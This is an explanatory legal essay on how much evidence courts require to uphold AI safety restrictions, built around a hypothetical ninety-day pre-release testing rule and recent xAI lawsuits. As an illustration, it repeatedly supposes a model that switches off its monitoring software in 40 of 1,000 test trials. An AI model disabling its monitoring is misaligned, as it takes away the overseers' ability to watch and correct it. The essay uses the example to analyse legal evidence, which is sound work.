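# How much evidence an AI safety restriction should need before courts or regulators accept it

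## Standards of review, burdens of proof and standards of proof

American states have begun to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define these models by the computation used to train them, the size of their developer, or both. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Other proposals would require outside testing. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a provision that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July 2026, which would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version lacks this provision, and the two chambers were still negotiating in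 early December. OpenAI has endorsed a plan for third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The evidence for AI safety restrictions is incomplete. The harms that worry legislators most have not occurred, so the case for a restriction rests on tests, smaller incidents and expert forecasts, and the case against it often rests on a different interpretation of the same evidence. A government acting on this evidence may restrict a model that would have caused no serious harm (a wrongful restriction) or leave unrestricted a model that then causes serious harm (a wrongful permission). How much evidence a restriction should need depends on how bad each mistake would be, and on law that long predates AI about proof and judges' power to overrule other officials.

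### The ninety-day rule

This section uses a hypothetical restriction, the ninety-day rule, to illustrate the legal questions. The rule bars a developer from releasing a model above a set capability threshold for 90 days unless an independent evaluator has tested it.

The developer has finished a model above the rule's threshold, wants to release it now, and regards the danger as speculative. The state wrote the rule and defends it with test results and expert testimony, but cannot point to a past catastrophe. The judge, who had no part in writing the rule and probably knows little about machine learning, must decide whether to uphold it.

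When the developer complains that "there is no proof" and the state replies that there is plenty, they may be disagreeing about any of four things:

1. Who must prove something?
2. What must that party prove?
3. How firmly must that party prove it?
4. How closely does a judge check a decision that someone else has already made?

The developer's complaint assumes that the state has to do the proving, that it has to prove harm and not a risk of harm, and that it has fallen short of some level of certainty, which the developer has not named. In a 1980 case about the federal workplace-safety agency's tighter limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, the lead opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court answered all four questions explicitly. The agency had to show, on substantial evidence, that a significant risk to health was at least more likely than not.

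### Who must prove: production and persuasion

The burden of proof has two parts. A party with the burden of production must present enough evidence for a reasonable factfinder (the judge, jury or official who decides the facts) to rule in its favor. If it cannot, it loses on that point without the factfinder weighing the two sides. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the factfinder.

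*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that the party with the burden of proof loses if nobody introduces any evidence. This matters a good deal for new technology. Suppose no one has tested whether a developer's model can help make a biological weapon. The state loses if it must prove the model dangerous, but wins if the developer must prove it safe.

The burden of persuasion also determines who wins when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule was unlawful. Under that rule, a worker claiming benefits won when the evidence was evenly balanced, which in effect moved the burden of persuasion onto whoever opposed the claim.

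The ninety-day rule places a burden on the developer, who must either obtain a test or wait. A lawsuit over whether the rule is constitutional involves a separate burden. Whether the state must justify the rule or the developer must discredit it depends on the level of scrutiny the judge applies, as Snider points out in *Challenging Laws*.

### How firmly: the standards of proof

A standard of proof fixes how sure the factfinder must be. American law has three in common use.

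Preponderance of the evidence is the lowest of the three standards of proof. Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, a guide for judges, explains it as a belief that the evidence for a fact outweighs the evidence against it. Any margin is enough, so lawyers often paraphrase the standard as "more likely than not" or "above 50%". Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which requires the factfinder to have a "firm belief" in the fact, in the words of *Burden of Persuasion*, an encyclopedia entry. Courts do not fix a percentage for it. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the most demanding standard, applies in criminal trials.

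Preponderance of the evidence is the default standard in civil cases because, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), it lets the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally. In that case, a food distributor had refused to pay its sales representatives overtime, and the trial judge ruled that the company had failed to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were exempt. The justices held that a preponderance was enough and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the company's evidence met that standard.

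A higher standard applies if a statute sets one, if the Constitution requires one, or in rare cases if the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual. The opinion's examples are confinement in a mental hospital, permanent loss of parental rights and loss of citizenship. A company facing a 90-day delay would struggle to show that its case is comparable, so unless the legislature wrote a higher standard into the 90-day rule, a dispute over whether a particular model exceeds the threshold would probably be decided by a preponderance of the evidence. It is fair to ask whether the two sides should share the risk of error equally when one risks a quarter's revenue and the other a catastrophe, but that is a question about what the law should be.

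### What must be proved: a risk or an event

The same standard of proof can require different evidence depending on what the state tries to prove. If the state tries to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that a developer's model will cause a catastrophe, it must show a probability above 50%, so it could not restrict a model with a 30% chance of killing a great many people. It could instead try to prove by a preponderance that the model carries at least a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, which means persuading the factfinder that the true figure is more likely than not to be 2% or higher.

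People often prove firmly that an event has a small chance of happening. The chance of throwing a double six with two fair dice is 1 in 36, or about 2.8%. Someone who has examined the dice can prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the chance exceeds 2%, but has no case for claiming that the next throw will be a double six.

Tests of AI models can work in the same way. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 opportunities to switch off the software that monitors it, and it does so 40 times. If the true rate were 2%, a count of 40 or more would occur in fewer than one in ten thousand such experiments. The evaluator can therefore be very confident that the rate in this test is above 2%. The state would need separate evidence of how often the model would do the same outside the test and how often a catastrophe would follow.

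Asylum law provides the clearest legal example. The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) concerned a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been imprisoned and tortured for his politics. Federal law offered her two kinds of protection. The first barred the government from deporting her to Nicaragua, but required her to show that persecution there was more likely than not. The second, asylum, was at the Attorney General's discretion and required only a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The Court held that a 10% chance of persecution could be enough. It borrowed an illustration from a scholar of refugee law, who imagined a country whose government kills every tenth man or sends him to a remote labor camp. A man who escapes from that country must establish by evidence that conditions there are as he describes, but he does not have to show that he would probably be the one in ten.

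Congress put both thresholds into the same statute and attached the lower one to the protection that officials were free to refuse. Whoever drafts an AI restriction faces the same choice about what the state must prove, and can decide separately how firmly the state must prove it.

They also have to say what they mean by "a 2% risk", because the phrase has two readings. It can describe a property of the model, about which experts may be wrong. Or it can describe the overall probability of catastrophe after allowing for the experts' doubts. Take two models. Experts are certain that model A carries a risk of exactly 2%. Model B divides them: they see a 10% chance that it has a grave flaw, in which case catastrophe is as likely as not, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The overall probability for model B is

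0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.05,

or 5%, which is more than twice the figure for model A. Yet if the statute treats risk as a property of the model, the state can prove "at least 2%" for model A under any standard, and fails for model B even on a preponderance, since model B most likely carries no risk at all. A statute that referred to the overall probability, given the available evidence, would cover both.

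### How closely a judge checks: the standards of review

Burdens and standards of proof guide whoever finds the facts first, while a standard of review guides someone, typically a judge, who later examines what a legislature, an agency or a lower court has decided. In *Concrete Pipe* (1993), a dispute over an employer's pension debts, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof concerns how sure the first factfinder must be that something is true, while a standard of review concerns how sure the reviewer must be that the factfinder made a mistake.

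Suppose an official finds it more likely than not that a developer's model exceeds the capability threshold, and a reviewing judge, reading the same papers, would put the probability at 45%. Under "clearly erroneous" review, a common standard for findings of fact, the judge may overturn the finding only with a "definite and firm conviction" that it is wrong. A judge at 45% has no such conviction, so the finding stands. Giving this weight to someone else's judgment is called deference. The U.S. Supreme Court justified it partly as a way to avoid doing the work twice, and partly because the first factfinder is better placed to assess the evidence, especially live witnesses. The second reason is weaker when the evidence is an evaluator's written report, which a judge can read as easily as an official can, though perhaps not understand as well.

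Drafters sometimes confuse standards of review with standards of proof. The pension statute in *Concrete Pipe* required an employer to show "by a preponderance" that a finding was "unreasonable or clearly erroneous". The justices called the combination incoherent because it left unclear how probable a mistake the employer had to show, and they read it as an ordinary preponderance requirement.

When someone challenges a statute as unconstitutional, judges choose among levels of scrutiny, also called tiers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) defines three of them for laws that affect speech. Under rational basis review, the most lenient, the judge upholds the law if any reasonably conceivable state of facts could provide a rational basis for it. The state needs no study to support the law, and the judge can uphold it for a reason that the legislators did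 not have in mind.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law advances an important interest, unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It need not have chosen the least restrictive measure available.

Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which in speech cases means it must be the least restrictive way to achieve that interest. The government finds this standard very difficult to satisfy in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*.

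A balancing test has no fixed threshold of this kind. The judge weighs what a rule achieves against the burden it places on the people subject to it, and the outcome depends on the facts of each case. Some balancing tests list factors to consider. For example, when an owner claims that a regulation amounts to a taking of property, judges look at the nature of the government's action, the severity of the economic impact, and the interference with the owner's reasonable investment expectations.

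The choice of tier can decide a case by itself. The Texas law in *Paxton* requires pornographic websites to check that their visitors are adults. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and suspended the law, partly because Texas could instead have encouraged parents to install filtering software. An appeals court applied rational basis review and lifted the suspension. The U.S. Supreme Court said that both had used the wrong test, applied intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law. The filtering software hardly mattered under intermediate scrutiny, because Texas no longer had to show that nothing milder would work.

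### Where the evidence meets a test

Evidence for the ninety-day rule could come under examination in five settings, and the demands differ in each.

The legislature acts first and has the most freedom. Legislators may hold hearings and commission studies, but no standard of proof governs their votes. The sponsors of the Texas law described online pornography as addictive and harmful to the developing brain, and they did not have to prove this before the law passed with one vote against it.

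An agency has less discretion than a legislature. If the legislature let an agency set the capability threshold in the ninety-day rule, the agency would have to gather evidence and give reasons for the number it chose. That evidence and reasoning would make up the record.

A court reviewing a statute applies one of the tiers of scrutiny. Both sides can usually present experts and studies that the legislators never saw, so a state that legislated on little evidence has some chance to strengthen its case in court. A court reviewing an agency's decision generally works from the agency's record and asks whether it supports the decision. If the agency left a study out of the record, it can rarely add it in court.

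The last setting is a request for an emergency order, usually a preliminary injunction, which suspends a rule while the lawsuit continues. The judge has to predict who will win, often before either side has finished collecting evidence, and also considers the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The state still bears its burden, even though the developer is the one asking for the order. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Paxton* recounts an earlier dispute about children and online pornography, in which strict scrutiny applied. The government had not shown that it was likely to meet that test, so the law stayed suspended. The justices were also uneasy that the factual record was more than five years old and no longer matched the technology.

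For any one model, the decision on an emergency order could settle a challenge to the ninety-day rule. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law on the disclosure of training data as it took effect at the start of 2026. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) report in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the first ruling came on March 4. The judge declined to suspend the law and thought it too early to tell whether it required more disclosure than necessary, but warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The appeal was still pending in June. At the same pace, a developer who sued on the first day of the ninety-day wait would get a first ruling with about four weeks left, and would have little reason to appeal.

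## Finding out which standard of review applies

Judges choose the standard of review, but lawyers can usually narrow the options by asking, in order, what the rule restrains, who made it, and which right the challenger invokes. The first question is the hardest because a single AI law often restrains several things, and each provision may need its own answer.

### The sorting procedure

A rule about frontier models can restrict training, release, the publication of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the model's outputs, or the company's own statements. Courts have decided few AI cases, so the starting points below are partly predictions.

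| What the rule restrains | Example | Likely starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A cap on computation | Rational basis review, as for other economic regulation |
| Release as a service | A waiting period before a chatbot opens to the public | Rational basis review, or intermediate scrutiny if the rule burdens speech |
| Publishing weights | A ban on posting the files online | Unsettled, with intermediate scrutiny the best guess |
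| Outputs | A ban on generating certain images | Strict scrutiny, if outputs are speech |
| The company's own statements | A duty to publish a safety plan | Anything from a lenient test for factual disclosures to strict scrutiny |

Further tests can apply depending on who makes the rule. An agency must also defend its record and its reasons. A state must respect the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily. If a state law treats local and outside companies alike, judges strike it down only if the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local benefit. The doctrine does not limit Congress, which also receives extra deference on national security, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's 2025 decision on TikTok. If an official must approve each release, a developer can also attack the rule as a prior restraint,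 a requirement to get permission before speaking, which judges distrust more than punishment after the fact.

A challenger may invoke several rights at once. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law that requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, the company relied on the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on equal protection grounds, objecting that the law exempts tools that advance diversity or compensate for past discrimination (LexisNexis, 2026). Each right has its own test, and the company can succeed if the law fails any one of them.

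Developers tend to lead with free speech, and the reason is simple. A company that complains only about lost revenue usually gets rational basis review, and will probably lose. If it can show that the rule restricts speech, the state has to produce evidence. (Montana has added a statutory right to compute, which gives developers there another route to closer review.)

### Code and model weights

The main precedents on software come from disputes over encryption and DVDs. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but federal export rules required a license. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbors, held that the source code was speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The panel found the licensing rules an unlawful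 prior restraint because they set no firm deadline for officials and gave applicants no recourse to a judge. It stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. The decision has little formal authority today because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but said that judges should also consider what the code can do, and indicated that intermediate scrutiny applies. The Second Circuit took the same approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), after Eric Corley's magazine posted a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at the program's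 ability to unlock discs and not at any idea it conveyed.

None of these cases concerned model weights. The argument for protecting weights is that researchers publish them, study them and build on them, much as programmers do with source code. But nobody can read a file of several hundred billion numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and most people who download one want to run it. This objection seems stronger for the typical user than for a researcher who takes models apart to see how they work. A court may not need to settle the matter, because even if it treats weights as speech and follows *Corley*, a state that restricts them because of what the model can do faces only intermediate scrutiny. *Bernstein* is the more serious risk for the state if the rule requires an official's permission to publish.

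### Model outputs

Three main arguments support treating model outputs as speech. First, readers have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. Second, developers help decide in training what a model will and won't produce, much as an editor does with a publication. Third, users often speak through the model, for instance when someone asks for help with a political leaflet and then hands it out. The U.S. Supreme Court protected video games as speech in *Brown* (2011), even though a player's choices determine much of what appears on the screen.

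The main argument against treating AI outputs as the developer's speech is that no person chose the particular words. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, when she asked whether a platform's owners are still making an expressive choice once they hand decisions about content to an AI tool. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A mother had brought the case after her teenage son's suicide. Developers also weaken their position when they tell courts that outputs are their speech but tell customers that they can't predict or control those outputs.

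The user's claim looks like the hardest for a state to answer, since a person who drafts a leaflet with software still has the right to publish it. But much of what worries AI safety regulators is conduct rather than speech under any theory. For example, a state can forbid a model from breaking into a server without deciding whether a chatbot's essay is protected.

### When a law makes a company speak

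Most frontier AI laws that American states have enacted require companies to publish or report something. These laws dictate what a company says, so courts apply strict scrutiny by default. Courts have two less strict tests for commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale.

The first standard, a form of intermediate scrutiny, comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements promoting electricity use. This standard requires the state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

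The second standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985), about a lawyer who offered to work for a share of any winnings but did not mention that clients who lost might owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts uphold most disclosure laws that they review under this standard.

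Judges disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. Some apply it to factual disclosures about products in general, while a minority would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements. They also disagree about what counts as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold trace the disagreement to a 2018 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required of crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial topic. A year later the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from cell phones, reasoning that the science was disputed but the subject was not a heated political one. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

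Under that second line of cases, a company could argue that any statement about the danger of frontier models is controversial, because experts disagree about how dangerous they are. The state would then lose the lenient test and need more evidence when unsettled science leaves it with the least.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 applied strict scrutiny to reporting duties. One of them, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce it. The court held that the law forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject, even though the assessments went to the state in confidence and not to the public. It upheld an order suspending the requirement.

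*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned reports by social media companies on how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the judges gave the example of whether a company counts posts about election fraud as misinformation. A company's view on that is protected speech, and writing it into a policy does not make it commercial speech. But the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

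In August 2025 the same court ruled the other way on an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report how they set their prices. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports are commercial speech and that the law survives intermediate scrutiny (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*). The manufacturers have asked the U.S. Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. In June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views, which they do for about a dozen petitions a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*).

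xAI filed a brief supporting the manufacturers. Burnham, Mehes, Nickas and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*, argue that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no stopping point, since consumers would also like to know how Rolex chooses its customers or how many hours a junior banker at Goldman Sachs works. They add that the lenient tests were made for companies that are already advertising, and have no place where a company would rather say nothing. The objection about limits is a fair one. Yet a footnote in the same brief accepts that "health and safety warnings" may also fall within *Zauderer*, because of their long history. A state defending an AI safety disclosure would want to quote it.

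### xAI v. Bonta

AB 2013, the California law that xAI is challenging, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the use of copyrighted or personal material, and the use of synthetic data. xAI objected that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow.

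Judge Jesus Bernal had to decide what kind of speech the summaries were before he could assess them. In extracts reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he reasoned that they were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare the models on the market. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to eliminate bias and so influence its models' output. The judge found that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that the statute did not require companies to report on bias or change their models.

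That left the two tests for commercial speech. Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test anyway, because the U.S. Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising and AB 2013 was even further from that setting.

The evidence on both sides was thin. Bernal accepted California's interest largely by inference, writing that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him faulting xAI for "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and he left room for xAI to prove later that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California could achieve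 transparency by requiring less.

In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, which weakens its claim that the law is vague. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without suing. If California accepts those summaries, xAI will struggle to show that compliance means giving away trade secrets.

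Bernal found the information before him insufficient and ruled against xAI, even though *Central Hudson* puts the burden on the state. That part of the order is open to criticism, because another judge could have held the same gap in the evidence against California.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI wants strict scrutiny. California argues that the training-data summaries are factual product disclosures and deserve a more lenient test. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, also supports a relaxed standard for accurate information about products, in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Companies must still publish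 their summaries while the appeal is pending.

The decision could affect California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315. The lawyers interviewed in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* said a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI would endanger all three. One of them, Ben Rashkovich, whose organization filed a brief against xAI, thought that outcome unlikely. A ruling for xAI on vagueness or trade secrets would probably do less damage to the other laws. SB 53, for example, lets companies redact trade secrets.

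### How misclassification happens

*X Corp. v. Bonta* is a clear example of a court using the wrong test. The trial judge saw a law that required companies to report on their own policies, applied *Zauderer*, and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit, reviewing the same statute and evidence, found that the reports had to include opinions on divisive political subjects and applied strict scrutiny.

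Mistakes about which standard applies usually come from relying on a law's label. "Transparency law" describes a statute's purpose, not whether a given provision requires a number, an existing document or an opinion. Companies make the opposite mistake when they describe a whole law by its most objectionable sentence, or by something a supporter said at a hearing, as xAI did with the labor federation's statement. Another mistake is to confuse how heavily a rule burdens a company with what kind of thing it restrains. A ban on selling a dangerous machine burdens the seller heavily but hardly restricts speech.

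Misclassification usually shows in the written ruling. The judge may go straight from the law's purpose to the test without stating what the provision restrains, or the reasoning may not match the test. For example, a judge who announces intermediate scrutiny has applied rational basis review if he or she upholds the law because legislators could reasonably have believed it would help, and strict scrutiny if he or she strikes it down because a milder measure exists. On appeal, either mismatch may matter more than anything in the expert testimony.

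### Early injunctions and xAI v. Ellison

Courts sometimes rule on AI laws without deciding which standard of review applies. Minnesota's HF 1606, which took effect on August 1, 2026, forbids companies to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that xAI called the law a ban on speech based on its content, and that the U.S. Justice Department supported xAI.

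xAI's argument against the law looked serious. Its lawyers pointed out that the law has no exception for consent, parody, medical images, or images that nobody shares. Techdirt's *Judge* (Masnick, 2026) notes that Minnesota's highest court had upheld an earlier law on sharing intimate images partly because it contained safeguards of this kind. Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He also found no irreparable harm, and thought that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply". According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the order does not discuss xAI's chances of winning, so it leaves open whether the argument was right.

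On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended the law while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that the order was a single sentence without reasons. xAI has lost once and won once, and neither order is authority on whether a state may ban this kind of output.

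At trial, the dispute would be about whether Minnesota's law is narrow enough. To get an injunction before then, the company must show not only good prospects at trial but also that it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favor suspending the law. It can fail on either of these additional points before the state has produced any evidence about whether the law is narrow enough. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that losing free-speech rights even briefly is irreparable harm, which is why Judge Frank's reliance on delay drew criticism. A state can also use its evidence of danger when the court balances the harms, because a judge who is unsure which tier applies may still hesitate to suspend a safety rule if a mistake could be irreversible.

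A developer that challenges the ninety-day rule before it has a covered model may face the objection that it lacks standing, meaning a concrete enough stake in the dispute to sue. Minnesota raised that objection, among others, when it asked the judge to dismiss xAI's case. If the developer waits until the model is finished, it may face the objection that it sued too late. The safest course is probably to sue soon after the governor signs the law, with evidence of a planned release.

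### Sorting the ninety-day rule

Suppose a state legislature enacts the ninety-day rule, and it delays a developer's release of a new model through an app. The state would call the rule a product-safety measure that applies whatever the model says, and ask for rational basis review. The developer would reply that a chatbot is an expressive product, like a video game, and that the rule silences it for three months. If the judge agrees with the developer, intermediate scrutiny is likely, because the rule applies regardless of the message. A prudent state would prepare its evidence for that test, even though the court might apply an easier one.

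The wording of the capability threshold could change which standard of review applies. A threshold based on computation, or on whether a model can break into secure systems, concerns what the model is or does, but one based on whether it will explain certain topics invites the argument that the state is restricting speech because of its content. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about advice to terrorist groups, because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said. The Court still upheld the law, but only after a more demanding review.

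The prior-restraint argument becomes stronger if the developer wants to publish the weights. Unlike the encryption rules in *Bernstein*, though, the ninety-day rule ends the wait on a fixed date and lets the developer end it sooner with a test by an independent evaluator instead of an official's permission. The rule would lose much of that advantage if the legislature let an official extend the wait at will.

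Suppose the legislature drops the waiting period and only requires the developer to publish a safety plan. That burden is much lighter, but the law could face a stricter test because it compels the company to speak. If the company must publish whatever plan it already has, or list which tests it ran and when, it would have to disclose only facts, much like the disclosures that the *X Corp.* judges were willing to allow. A duty to assess how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and to explain what the company will do about it, is closer to the assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

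The state would also have to connect the plan to a commercial transaction. That was easy enough for AB 2013, since training data affects how well a product works for its buyer. But a plan to prevent a biological attack mainly protects people who will never buy the product. The state could answer that hospitals and banks want to know how carefully a supplier tests its models, and it would do well to collect evidence from such customers before anyone sues. It could also put the duty to test and the duty to publish in separate sections of the statute, so that a judge who strikes down the duty to publish can leave the duty to test in force.

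## What each standard of review demands in evidence

The same evidence can be more than a state needs under one standard of review and far too little under another. Suppose the state defends the 90-day rule with the same facts under each standard. As in the earlier example, an independent evaluator found that a model switched off its monitoring software in 40 of 1,000 trials. The state's experts believe that a model that does this in ordinary use could take part in a serious attack, for example on a power grid, before anyone noticed. The developer's experts think this is very unlikely. Nobody knows how often the behavior would occur outside the test. An evaluation takes about six weeks. The developer is based in another state and expects a full 90-day delay to cost it $40 million in sales.

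### Rational basis review

The leading case on rational basis review, *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), concerned companies that put a satellite dish on an apartment building and ran cables to the residents. Federal law required a local franchise if the system linked separately owned buildings, but not if the buildings shared an owner or manager. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that an appeals court had found no rational basis for the distinction, because the usual reason for local franchising is that cables cross public streets, and these cables did not.

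The justices reversed, holding that a legislative choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". They then suggested two possible reasons themselves. Congress might have thought that systems under one owner would usually be too small to be worth regulating, or it might have worried that the first company to put up a dish could wire the neighboring buildings cheaply and gain a monopoly.

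Under *Beach*, the challenger has to "negative every conceivable basis which might support" the law (quoted in *Successful Rational Basis Claims*, 1999), including reasons nobody has yet put forward. In *The Rational Basis Test*, a critical history, Shelton (2021) hopes that the doctrine peaked with *Beach* and another decision from the same month.

Even good evidence against a law may not be enough to strike it down. Minnesota banned the sale of milk in throwaway plastic containers but allowed paper cartons. After hearing the evidence, a trial judge found that the ban would not achieve its environmental goals. The Supreme Court still upheld it in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), because whether the ban would achieve those goals was at least debatable.

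The ninety-day rule would almost certainly survive this test. The state could win without mentioning the 40 incidents, by arguing that outside evaluators sometimes notice what a company's own staff miss. To defeat the rule, the developer would need to show a flaw like the one in a 1973 case about food stamps. Congress had denied food stamps to households of unrelated people, apparently to exclude hippies, and the Court held that a wish to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate purpose.

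### Intermediate scrutiny and the cable television cases

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs evidence but can combine it with prediction. The main authorities are two decisions in a dispute between Turner Broadcasting and the federal government. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it feared that the companies would otherwise drop the stations and that many would then fail. Roughly 40% of households had no cable and depended on those stations.

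In the first decision, *Turner I* (1994), the Court held that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will alleviate them directly and materially. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, added that legislators often have to forecast events without complete evidence, so judges should ask whether they drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. Justice Marshall had already written for the Court that an agency's forecast did not require complete factual support, in a 1978 case about companies that owned both a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same town.

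Despite its deference to Congress, the Court first sent the case back, since the government had no evidence that stations had gone bankrupt or lost serious revenue because cable companies dropped them. Eighteen months of further factfinding produced tens of thousands of pages, and in *Turner II* (1997) the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The majority asked whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable, which is easier to show than that it was correct, and said that Congress need not wait until the entire harm has occurred. The new evidence also showed that the law placed a light burden on cable systems, since about 95% of them did not have to drop any programming.

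### What the government proved about TikTok

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the best recent guide to how much of a case can rest on prediction. A 2024 law effectively banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American operation. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the government's purpose, protecting users' data from China, was unrelated to what people said on the app.

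The government's argument had several steps, and its evidence was much better for some than for others.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| TikTok collects detailed data about its 170 million American users, and about people in their contact lists | Hardly disputed |
| Chinese law lets the government demand this data from ByteDance | Documented in the public record |
| China has spent years gathering data on Americans | Documented in the public record |
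| China will obtain data through TikTok | Prediction, with no example in the opinion |
| China will use the data for blackmail or espionage | Prediction |

TikTok attacked the fourth step, arguing that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting the same information. The justices accepted that China might not yet have used TikTok in this way. They asked only whether the government's conclusion that it might do so was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and did not try to estimate the probability. The documented steps made the inference reasonable, because China had the legal power to get the data and a record of wanting data like it.

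The Court deferred to the government for two reasons. One was the national security and foreign policy setting, to which the ABA Journal linked the deference. The other was the duty to give "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress," which came from *Turner I*, a case about cable television. A government can therefore rely on that duty even when no foreign adversary is involved.

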